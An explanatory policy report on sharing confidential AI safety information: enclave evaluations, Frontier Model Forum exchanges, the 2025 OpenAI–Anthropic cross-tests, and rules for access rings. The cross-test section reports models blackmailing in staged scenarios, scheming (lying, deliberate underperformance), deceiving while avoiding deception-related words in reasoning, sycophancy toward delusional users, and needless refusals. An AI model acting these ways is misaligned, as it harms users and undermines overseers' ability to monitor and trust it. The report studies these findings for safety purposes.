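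Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report by Trask and colleagues supports a more qualified claim, because the pilot departed from the ideal procedure in three ways:

- **Some code escaped inspection.** Gemini used Google's own versions of some operations, and replacing them with public ones would have taken too much engineering work. The parties therefore could not inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
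- **Outsiders could not fully reproduce the software.** The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, and outsiders have validated the process for building it. But each build uses private signing keys, so an outsider can't rebuild it independently and get the same hash.
- **Google helped to verify its own enclave.** Its services signed and checked the attestation report.

The last point matters more because the enclave also ran on Google's cloud. Enclaves normally protect a customer as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude, but in the pilot the cloud provider was also the developer that was not supposed to see the questions.

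A cloud provider also has physical access to the computers. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a technical meeting on verifying AI development, warns that enclaves usually offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which presents an earlier prototype, mentions another weakness, side channels, where an attacker infers a secret from indirect signs such as timing.

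There is no sign that Google tried to read the questions. The pilot probably protected well against the more likely problem, accidental leakage of test questions into training data. It would protect less well against a developer determined to cheat. Running the enclave on another company's cloud, with an independent party checking the attestation, would remove much of this weakness.

Size is a more immediate obstacle. The pilot ran on a single NVIDIA H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes. Even a two-terabyte model would need 25 such chips for its weights alone. According to *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, some of NVIDIA's newer chips can work together in this protected mode in groups of up to eight. Trask and colleagues want to extend the method to clusters of many machines next.

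Speed seems to be less of a problem. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5 per cent, though they take that figure from NVIDIA, which sells the chips. In their experience, legal agreements and human code review are now the main bottleneck.

An enclave also can't show by itself that a developer supplied the model customers will use, so an evaluator that can't see the weights needs some other proof. Participants at the AViD workshop discussed ways to prove which version of a model is running, and Anthropic has promised to develop a prototype that ties each output to a particular set of weights.

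### Why investigators still have to read the files

Enclaves suit a fixed test because both sides can agree beforehand on the questions, the program and the form of the result. Such a test can examine more than a model's inputs and outputs. Tinfoil (2026), a company that supplies enclave technology, describes work on tests of this kind with Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. The weights stay in the enclave, and the auditor receives only the results of the agreed computation.

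An investigator looking into an incident can't define the work so precisely, because each file may raise a new question. Three people investigated the Hugging Face break-in for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and they reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts, according to MINT Research. In an enclave, they would have needed OpenAI to approve a new program each time they wanted to follow an unexpected lead. OpenAI could have inferred from each request what they suspected, and refused any it found inconvenient.

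Deciding what the enclave should release would also be difficult. A test score reveals little about the questions, but an investigator may need to read an agent's exact words to judge whether it was deceiving someone. Releasing those words would release the confidential material, while releasing only a count of suspicious messages would require the investigator to trust the rule the program used to count them.

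Attestation would not help much with missing or misleading records either. It can prove that a program searched a set of files, but not that the developer included every relevant file. Investigators often learn about such gaps by talking to staff, which a program agreed in advance could not do. For example, an employee might mention a warning that nobody wrote down, and the investigator can then ask who received it and what they did.

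For this kind of work, developers can at least limit the number of copies. The three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises, and METR's staff at Anthropic use laptops that Anthropic supplies. If the files stay on the developer's systems, a fault in the assessor's database can't expose them. But the investigators will remember what they read, so the assessor still needs its rules on codenames, conversation and public comment.

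Participants at the AViD workshop also raised the possibility of having AI models analyse confidential material and release only aggregated findings. An AI investigator inside an enclave could follow leads without showing the files to a person. But the AI agents that helped with the Hugging Face investigation often made mistakes, and the human investigators could check their work against the transcripts. If nobody outside the enclave could read the files, a mistake that the AI stated confidently could enter the findings unchecked.

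## What rival developers share with one another

Frontier developers also exchange some safety information directly with one another. The broadest known arrangement is an agreement among the six members of the Frontier Model Forum: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### What the Forum's agreement covers

The Forum announced the agreement on 28 March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, every member had signed, after about a year in which the Forum worked with the companies' experts and lawyers on its scope and legal protections. Sharing is voluntary and began among members only. It covers three kinds of information:

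- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, where someone plants harmful examples in a model's training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to break into frontier models or manipulate them. Members can share who might be responsible, how they attack and what technical traces they leave.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

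Northmoor, the hypothetical developer with six items to sort, could share its jailbreak and its safeguard's failure rates as vulnerabilities. Its score on the biological test would count as information about a capability of concern. Its training method for reducing deception doesn't clearly fit any of the categories, and its release date fits none of them.

The companies had already tried something similar with material they were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

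According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members have since shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". The jailbreak collections are probably the most useful of these, because a company can run them against its own model and see which ones work. "Enhanced safety protocols" could mean anything from the design of a new filter to a page of advice. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which are questions that either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask.

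Little is public about how companies pass items to one another. The Forum says it has built legal and technical infrastructure for confidential exchange and brings together the teams working on the relevant defences. It has not explained whether a company sends an item to the Forum's staff or directly to other members, whether every member receives it, or whether the sender can stay anonymous.

The Forum has not published the agreement's text, the number of items exchanged or the names of the companies that contributed them. It also has not described any penalty for a member that shares nothing or misuses what it receives. A company could therefore sign and contribute very little without outsiders knowing. The Forum, which the industry funds, says the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gives no examples. Each year, it could publish the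 number of items in each category and the number of members that contributed, without helping an attacker.

Members also need a common way to describe how serious a vulnerability is. The Forum has released a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale has four measures, each scored from zero to three:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do
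- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how easy it is to use
- how easy it is to find

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. The ability a jailbreak adds counts most toward the rating, so one that only helps someone do what cheap criminal services already offer would get a low rating however well it worked. With a common scale, a company could warn the others that it had found a critical jailbreak before it was ready to send them the method. The Forum is taking comments on the draft until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then.

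### How sharing differs from reporting and response

People often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief published in May, separates them:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
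| When it happens | Continually, usually before anything goes wrong | After an incident, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Who takes part | Developers, researchers and governments | The developer and a public authority | The developer's own teams, those affected and any outside help |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Public oversight | Stopping the harm and recovering |
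| Usual basis | Voluntary | A legal duty | Operational need |

A developer could do incident response and regulatory reporting very well without ever sharing information with its rivals. Suppose that its AI agents get out of a test environment and into another company's computers. Incident response means shutting the agents down and helping the other company secure its systems. Regulatory reporting means filing a report with a regulator if the law requires one. Information sharing means telling rival developers how the agents got out, so that they can check their own test environments.

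The Forum's agreement covers only sharing, and none of its three categories is specifically for incidents. A member could describe the escape as a vulnerability or as evidence of a dangerous capability, but the Forum has not published any requirement to do so.

The brief recommends voluntary sharing for near misses and early warning signs that are too minor for a formal report. It also warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to reporting duties. This is plausible, since a company's lawyers would probably advise silence if every warning to a rival could start an investigation. But the companies that fund the Forum would also have to file the reports, so they benefit from narrow reporting rules. A sensible law could avoid making sharing itself a trigger for reporting, but still require a report on any sufficiently serious incident, even if the company has already told its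 rivals. Otherwise a company could escape its duty to report an incident by sharing it first.

### Why rivals agreed to fight distillation together

Bloomberg provided some outside evidence that companies use the Forum's channel. Its article *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) cited people familiar with the matter who said the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation.

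Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". It has many legitimate uses, but it becomes adversarial when someone does it on a large scale in breach of the terms set by the teacher's owner. For example, someone might open thousands of accounts, ask the teacher millions of questions and train a competing model on the answers.

Companies can detect attempts to copy their models more easily if they share information. Suppose that a copier sends 10,000 suspicious requests a day to each of three companies, and each company investigates only when it sees more than 20,000. None of them would investigate, although together they receive 30,000. Similarly, if one company finds a group of fraudulent accounts and shares the details, the others can look for the same payment information or network addresses.

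This was an easy subject to agree on because the same outsiders harm all three companies. A company that warns its rivals about a copier reveals almost nothing about how it built its own model. It also gains when they act on the warning, because a copier it has blocked could otherwise copy one of their models and still catch up. Sharing a training method, by contrast, makes the recipient a stronger competitor. The April exchange therefore shows that rivals can cooperate against a common opponent, but it is weak evidence that they would share information that mainly helps one another.

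The exchange can also be defended on safety grounds. The Forum's executive director told a committee of the US Congress that distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). If the copier then releases the student model openly, anyone can misuse those abilities with no filter to stop them. Fudan University (2026) is more critical, describing distillation as a widely accepted industry technique that American companies have presented as theft and a threat to national security. Both the commercial motive and the safety motive would lead the companies to share the same information, so the exchange doesn't show which mattered more.

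Rival developers may not be sure how much the law lets them share with one another. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

### The tests OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for signs of misalignment and other safety problems. They published their findings on 27 August. Newer models have since overtaken all the ones they tested, so the results are mainly useful as a record of how two rivals worked together.

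Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models were already on sale, and each company reached the other's through an API, the interface that software developers use to send requests to a model. Both companies relaxed some of the safety filters that operate outside the model and block certain requests or answers, which let the testers see how the model itself behaved. The companies also exchanged results before publication to avoid serious misunderstandings.

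*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the work. One of Anthropic's main tools was an AI agent, based on Claude, that played the user in thousands of simulated conversations. Another copy of Claude then scored the tested model's behaviour, usually without being told which model it was. Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 complied more readily with clearly harmful requests, including requests for help planning terrorist attacks and making bombs, and a simple direct request was often enough. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. Models sometimes ended up encouraging users who appeared to have delusions.

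OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models followed a system's standing instructions well when a user tried to override them. The models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and were more easily misled by harmful requests phrased in the past tense. But after reading a large sample of the apparent failures on one jailbreak test, OpenAI's staff concluded that errors by the automated grader caused most of the gap.

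Some of the results had numbers attached:

| Behaviour tested | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in a staged scenario | Anthropic | o3 in 9% of runs, o4-mini in 1% |
| Needless refusals in extreme scenarios | Anthropic | o3 in about 4% of conversations, Sonnet 4 in under 1% |
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Perfect scores for Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 |
| Factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70%, while o3 and o4-mini refused less and made more errors |
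| Scheming in 13 staged tasks, each run 100 times | OpenAI | Lowest rates for o3 and Sonnet 4, with almost no difference between the companies |

Scheming here includes lying, deliberately doing badly on a test, and breaking a promise to a supervisor. OpenAI had developed most of these tasks by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller models, so the tasks might have missed weaknesses particular to Claude.

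Anthropic's tools put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage in a different way, because many of the tests made the models write commands as plain text instead of using the method OpenAI had designed for them. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6 per cent of these conversations, almost certainly for this reason. Anthropic also had to modify the blackmail scenario for o3 and o4-mini, so their figures can't be compared with those for other models. Both companies warned against precise comparisons. The tests could show that a model sometimes behaved badly but were a poor way to decide which company's models were safer.

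Access to the models' reasoning was uneven too. Bowman and colleagues could not use tests that depended on reading a model's private reasoning. OpenAI could read at least some of Claude's reasoning, and found that Opus 4 often avoided words associated with deception even while deceiving. By contrast, o3 was usually explicit when it planned to lie. This difference is useful to anyone who monitors reasoning, and Anthropic might not have noticed it without a comparison.

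OpenAI and Anthropic each gave the other a somewhat less filtered version of a product it already sold, and each saw the findings early. Neither company's account mentions handing over a confidential safety document. Most of the benefit came from having people with different tests look for faults. For example, OpenAI said Anthropic's work on whistleblowing by models covered a less conventional area than OpenAI's own priorities.

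### A dispute over access and a second deal

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude between the end of the tests and the publication of the results. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model* dates this to 29 July 2025, and the news came out on 1 August. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic objected that OpenAI's engineers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing services.

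OpenAI called its use of Claude "industry standard" and said it was disappointed to lose access, because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. TechCrunch's *Anthropic cuts off OpenAI’s access to its Claude models* adds that Anthropic promised to keep access open for "benchmarking and safety evaluations". TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety test rival models* reports that OpenAI later said the dispute had nothing to do with the joint tests.

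That may be true, but the dispute shows a problem with this kind of access. A company that gives a rival's model thousands of coding tasks can learn both how safely the model handles them and how its own next product compares. Anthropic's exception for benchmarking doesn't remove the problem, because a company can use benchmark scores for product development as easily as for safety work.

The two companies also disagreed about how hard it would be to repeat the exercise. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run overall, though it wanted more standard tools. Bowman and colleagues said direct coordination took substantial logistical effort and would be only a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. They thought publishing test materials would reach more developers with less work, and Anthropic has released several of its own. But published materials can't fully replace a joint test,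 because an outsider who downloads them still needs the company being tested to relax its filters.

OpenAI and Anthropic neared a deal for a second round of testing each other's models in 2026, before that summer's security incidents, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, says the deal would have been legally binding and given each company API access to the other's commercial models. Neither company could have retained the other's data from the tests.

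A ban on keeping data would make sense for both companies. It would prevent the tested company from keeping the tester's private questions and the tester from keeping the model's outputs, which could be used to distill the model. But neither company could easily check that the other had deleted everything.

Accounts of what happened next conflict. On 22 September, Rai described the negotiations as continuing. Two days later, Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal had reached the contracts stage and then quietly fallen through. Both accounts followed The Information's reporting, so they are not independent. Neither company has published results from a second test.

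### What changed after the incidents of July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's disclosure of three further intrusions gave developers more reason to exchange information. In mid-September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Claims Journal as *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The talks appeared to be about cooperation on safety and not a broader agreement to slow development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Lehane also said OpenAI didn't think it needed an antitrust exemption for this work.

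The three companies also plan to create a body that would set safety standards. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* says they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Common standards could make safety documents easier to compare, but a company can meet a standard without showing its rivals the evidence.

Another group's proposal deals more directly with incidents. On 4 August, members of NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance, which includes over 120 organisations, announced plans for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Under the draft principles listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, organisations would confidentially report security incidents and near misses, notify anyone affected and analyse the causes together, and no single company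 would control the findings.

SAFE's supporters argue that existing schemes for reporting software flaws don't suit AI agents. When a researcher finds a flaw in ordinary software, the maker can usually identify the faulty version and fix it. But an agent may misbehave in one run and not the next, with no single fault to fix. Jacob Krell, a security specialist at Suzu Labs, thinks near misses would be the most valuable thing to share, because nobody publishes cases where an agent tested a boundary and failed to cross it. SAFE could fill a gap in the Forum's categories, but it was only a proposal when its backers announced it.

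There is no public evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google shared its internal records of the summer's incidents with the others. The talks may have led to a private exchange. If so, the public can't tell whether it included the agents' transcripts, a summary of the causes or only general advice.

### What rivals still keep from one another

There is also no public evidence that a frontier developer has given a rival its unredacted risk report, its training methods or access to a model before release. The joint tests of 2025 used models that were already public, and the deal discussed in 2026 would have covered only commercial models. The Forum's channel is confidential, so members could have shared more than outsiders know. For example, they could have used the channel's category for capabilities of concern to warn that an unreleased model can do something dangerous. But such a warning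 would reveal much less than a report on how the company trained the model.

The items that rivals are known to have exchanged help the recipient protect its systems or find faults in its models, but reveal little about how the sender improves its products. A full risk report contains both kinds of information, often in the same argument. If Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview left out the training details, for example, a rival could still learn about monitoring failures but couldn't properly check the continuity argument.

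A developer could share sections of a report instead of the whole. Anthropic could have shared the sections on the failure of its biological-weapons filters, but no public source shows that rivals received a fuller account than the published report.

In October 2026, people familiar with talks between the companies and outside evaluators said that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals. The Indian Express reports that two measures are under discussion. A company's employees would observe the evaluators as they work, and anyone embedded at one company would be barred from working at another at the same time. Developers with this concern are unlikely to give rivals the same information directly.

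## Who may join a ring and what members may do with what they learn

A developer that fears losing its secrets to a rival or an evaluator can limit who may join an access ring. It can also impose use restrictions, which are rules on what members may do with the material. For example, it could let a rival's safety team test a jailbreak on the rival's own filters, but forbid the rival to use the jailbreak in advertisements comparing the safety of their models.

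### Five tests for membership

Each of the main tests keeps out some people who would be useful members:

| Test | What an applicant has to show | Who is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Security standard | It can protect the material from theft and accidents | Small organisations and many academics |
| Need to know | The material bears on a task it is doing | Curious colleagues and most senior executives |
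| Independence | It has no significant ties to the company it assesses | Firms that sell the company other services, and its recent employees |
| Reciprocity | It gives comparable material in return | Free riders, and small developers with little to offer |
| Jurisdiction | It answers to courts and a government that the other members trust | Developers in hostile countries, and possibly members' foreign staff |

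An assessor that fails the security test may still be able to read the file on the developer's own systems. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose "clean rooms" for the most sensitive technical material. These are computing environments with no outside network connection, where readers can't use the clipboard, attach a drive or capture the screen. For a few items, such as the keys that encrypt model weights, the reader would have to visit a secure room at the developer's headquarters. The proposal is for auditors who report to the company's board, but it would work just as well for an outside assessor.

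Gomez and colleagues also show how a need-to-know test could divide a single audit team. General auditors would read policies and finance records on ordinary company systems, and only technical evaluators would enter the clean room. The same test should exclude most of a rival's senior managers, because they don't need to read jailbreaks.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when they move between industry and auditing. Cooling-off periods make auditors less likely to go easy on a company they hope to join, but they also keep out people who have just left a developer and may know best where to look for problems. The six companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI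 accord on Thursday* (2026), but the milestones it lists don't include a standard for the auditor's independence.

A reciprocity requirement gives members a reason to contribute, but a start-up with three safety researchers may have no new jailbreaks to share, even though it needs warnings more than a large company does. A ring could accept other contributions from it, such as prompt reports of its own incidents. Reciprocity makes no sense for auditors, because they have no models of their own, and no rival developer could pass an independence test. A ring that includes both therefore needs a separate admission test for each group.

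A member's jurisdiction matters because the ring's rules must be enforceable there, and because the member's government may be able to demand the material. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that a US government framework for testing advanced models, completed in August 2026, relies on voluntary cooperation and was never meant for developers from adversarial nations. A jurisdiction test can also apply to individuals. In the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), senators asked the administration what public standards it uses to restrict access to models, including access by foreign nationals. A strict nationality rule could prevent some of a member's own safety team from seeing the material. Excluding a whole country also makes safety worse, because a jailbreak that works on American models may work on Chinese ones too.

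### How the chance of a leak grows with membership

Suppose that each of n people in a ring has a probability p of leaking something in a given year. The chance that any one of them keeps the secret is 1 − p. If the leaks are independent, the chance that everyone does is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The figures below are illustrative, not measured:

| People in the ring | Chance of a leak if p = 1% | Chance of a leak if p = 0.2% |
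|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 2% |
| 50 | 39% | 10% |
| 200 | 87% | 33% |

In a ring of 50, cutting each person's risk of leaking from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent helps about as much as removing 40 people, so training and good security can make up for some extra members. The formula also assumes that everyone is equally careful, which they won't be. Ten people with a 5 per cent risk each would give a 40 per cent chance of a leak, about the same as 50 people at 1 per cent.

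The risk of a leak grows with the time people keep a file, just as it grows with the number of people who have it. Ten people who keep a file for five years are about as likely to leak it as 50 people who keep it for one year, which is a good reason to make members return material early.

Independence means that one person's leak doesn't change the chance of another's. That is unrealistic for colleagues who share a server, because a single fault could expose all their copies. If leaks cluster and each person's average risk stays the same, the chance of at least one leak is lower than the formula gives, but each leak may be worse because it can involve several people's files. A tenth reader at one company probably adds less risk than the first reader at a new one, who brings another organisation's computers and habits into the ring.

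### The dispute over "trusted partners"

A small ring leaks less, but it leaves the users of excluded developers exposed to known jailbreaks. If customers treat membership as a sign of quality, the ring can also help the largest companies stay ahead.

This is hard to assess when the membership rules are secret, as a dispute in the United States shows. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) told officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber abilities. A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and would help the government choose those partners. The partners would receive early access to models rather than safety documents, but choosing them raises the same questions as choosing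 a ring's members.

The administration presented the framework to a group of leading companies on 4 August and decided not to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended. The public and much of the industry still didn't know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. A model reportedly had to be both "state-of-the-art" and a "national-security risk" to be covered, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either term. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether foreign governments could be partners. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that even the companies involved were "essentially relying on memory". Members that can't reread the rules will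 find it hard to follow them or to challenge a decision.

Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers largely missed the preview. Some of them make open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the framework appears to leave such models out. Nolan describes one view that this could help the makers of open-weight models catch up because they face fewer hurdles, and an opposite view that customers might prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies working with open weights weren't sure whether they could submit a model.

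On 9 September, 28 groups from across the political spectrum asked the president to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench their models. The groups accepted that some portions might have to stay confidential, but not the standards, requirements, structure or operational details. The framework was still unpublished a day later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

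In response to critics, an administration official said it was working with "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which had all commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, argued for a "flexible" structure because formal regulation would be out of date almost at once, The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports. But the government could publish flexible rules and still revise them whenever it liked.

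The reports show that smaller companies had less information than large ones, but they don't show that the smaller companies lost business as a result. Hiding the partners' names is also reasonable, because a public list would help hackers find organisations with early access to powerful models. That reason doesn't apply to the selection criteria. The government could publish the criteria, the number of partners in each sector and a way to apply, and keep only the names secret. A ring of developers could do the same. It could also send outsiders a simplified warning when the full item is too dangerous to share widely.

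### What the Traffic Light Protocol covers

Cybersecurity teams have long had to tell recipients how far they may pass on a warning. Many use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines four labels and a stricter form of one of them. A developer could apply them to its safety file before sending parts of it to a rival:

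| Label | Who may receive the information | Possible use in a safety file |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals to whom the source gives it | A training method |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Those in the recipient's organisation who need it | A working jailbreak |
| TLP:AMBER | As above, plus clients who need it | Signs of an attack that clients must look for themselves |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | A general description of a new type of jailbreak |
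| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A safeguard's overall failure rate |

The source can add restrictions, and recipients need its explicit permission to share more widely. The labels are quick to use and hard to misread, which matters when a warning is urgent.

Some of the definitions could still cause confusion outside cybersecurity. If the source doesn't define "community", a recipient should assume that a GREEN label allows sharing with the whole cybersecurity community. A developer that wanted to limit sharing to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum would have to say so. "Clients" means people who receive cybersecurity services from an organisation, and it isn't obvious whether that includes the customers of an AI model. AMBER+STRICT avoids this question because it doesn't allow sharing with clients.

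The protocol's main limitation is that it restricts sharing but not use. Someone who receives a training method marked RED could obey the label by telling nobody and still use the method in their own work. FIRST says that it did not design the labels for licensing terms or for rules on handling and encryption. The Chatham House Rule, which FIRST distinguishes from its labels, is even less suitable for a training method, because it lets people use what they hear at a meeting as long as they don't reveal who said it. That could suit a developer that wants to describe an embarrassing incident anonymously, but not one that wants to keep a commercial lead.

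### Rules on use

The June executive order treats "use" and "nondisclosure" as separate requirements for the government's access to models. An agreement between rivals should also separate them, and should begin by stating what the recipient may use the material for. A purpose such as "to improve safety" is too broad, because a developer can describe much of its training research that way. A narrower purpose, such as "to find out whether your filter misses the attached prompts", allows little beyond that one test.

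Model training needs its own rule because a rival's file can affect a model in two ways that a rule against only "copying" might not cover. Staff might apply a method they read about, or the text itself might get into the training data. The text could get in by accident if an employee pasted the file into an AI assistant and the company later trained on the conversation.

A company can also benefit from a file without using any of its technical content. If a report describes a serious fault that will take months to fix, a rival's managers could guess that the next launch will be late and bring their own forward. The agreement should therefore forbid recipients from using the material in decisions about products, prices, hiring or release dates.

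It is reasonable to require a developer that sees a rival's confidential safety documents not to discuss them in public. But if the rival makes a misleading claim about its model, the developer that has read the evidence may be the only outsider who knows. That developer should be able to take the matter to an agreed assessor, and the agreement should never stop it from reporting a danger to the authorities.

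Google and Meta are listed companies, so an unpublished safety finding that would delay a model could move their share prices, and perhaps those of their suppliers. Members shouldn't trade on what they have read or pass tips to others. The rule should also cover bets on prediction markets, which METR already warns its staff about.

When the work ends, the recipient should return or destroy the file, its notes and any summaries that an AI system made.

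### What a clean team can and can't do

Companies that plan to merge have a similar problem. They need to see each other's prices, customers and plans to value the deal, but they remain competitors until it closes, and it might fall through. For this reason, and to comply with competition law, they often use a clean team, a named group who may see the other company's confidential material but stay out of decisions in which it would give an advantage. Many members are outside advisers. The team tells managers what they need to know, such as the total savings to expect, without revealing what each customer pays. Rules and technical controls, together called an information barrier, keep the material from everyone else in the company.

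Gomez and colleagues cite the US Federal Trade Commission's clean-team protocols as a precedent for their clean rooms. A clean team would be a suitable recipient for most of a rival's safety file. Its members could run the rival's jailbreaks against their own company's filters, then tell the engineers which kinds of requests got through. The engineers could fix the filters without seeing the prompts.

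A training method is harder to share through a clean team. In a merger, managers need only the team's conclusions, but a training method makes a rival's models safer only if the people who train them know how to use it. The clean team must either tell its company only whether the method works or pass the method on and breach the information barrier. Staffing the team is also difficult, because the people best able to judge a training method are usually those who train models, and few companies would willingly take them off that work for months.

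### Rules for reading a rival's training method

Suppose that developer A has found a training method that reduced deception in its model, like the one in Northmoor's records, and agrees to let developer B read an account of it. In plain words, the rules might be:

1. Five people from B's safety staff may read the account, once A has approved their names. None of them trains B's products or plans its releases, and none will do so until six months after they last open the file.
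2. They may use the account only to judge whether the method works and to look for the same kind of deception in B's models.
3. They read it on A's system and make no copies. They keep their notes where only the five of them can open them.
4. They may tell colleagues whether the method seems to work and which signs of deception to look for, but not how the method works.
5. They may try the method on small test models, which they then delete. B may not use it on any other model. Nobody may put the account or the notes into training data, or into an AI system that stores them.
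6. If B wants to use the method in its products, it can ask A for a licence. A answers within 30 days and gives reasons if it refuses.
7. B may not use the account to decide what to build, whom to hire or when to release a model.
8. Before anyone reads the account, B gives an independent assessor a sealed, dated copy of its own research on deception. B may go on using that research, anything that becomes public, and anything its other staff discover without help from the five.
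9. The readers don't discuss the method in public. If they believe A has misled the public about it, they tell A and the assessor. They remain free to report dangers and crimes to the authorities.
10. The readers don't trade shares or place bets using what they have learned, or help anyone else to do so.
11. Access ends after 60 days. B then destroys its notes and confirms in writing that it has done so. The readers keep the method secret until A publishes it.
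12. B tells A about any suspected breach within 24 hours.

The sealed copy protects both companies. Without it, A could accuse B of stealing an idea that B already had, and B's lawyers might reasonably advise against reading the account. The licence rule matters most for safety. If B could never use the method, the exchange would test A's claim but wouldn't make B's models more honest.

### Why misuse is hard to prove

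B could follow the rules on copying, notes and deletion exactly and still benefit from the method. A reader who knows that a certain change to training reduces deception can't forget it. A year later, the change may seem obvious, and the reader may sincerely believe it was their own idea. B can also skip any approaches that A's account says didn't work, and nothing in B's finished model will show that it did.

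Even when B's method looks exactly like A's, B may have found it independently. Let m be the chance that B misuses A's account within a year. Let d be the chance that B would find the same method within the year without misusing it. If misuse always produces the method and A always notices when B has it, the chance that misuse explains the resemblance is:

m / (m + (1 − m)d)

Suppose that m is 10 per cent. If the method is a natural next step in the field, d might be 30 per cent, and the chance of misuse would be 27 per cent. If the method is so odd that d is 2 per cent, the chance of misuse would be 85 per cent. These figures are also illustrative, but they show why a resemblance is much stronger evidence of misuse when the idea is strange than when it is obvious. Frontier developers hire from the same small group of researchers and read the same papers, so they will often reach the same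 idea at about the same time.

In practice, A might never notice that B is using the method, because a drop in deception could have many causes. A has to notice the use before it can ask whether B copied the method.

### How well the remedies work

**Access logs** record who opened a file, when and for how long. Gomez and colleagues say that logs make it possible to detect misuse of intellectual property. Logs can reveal suspicious reading, such as someone opening every page at midnight on their last day of access, and can clear a researcher who never opened the file. But they can't show what a reader later did with an idea.

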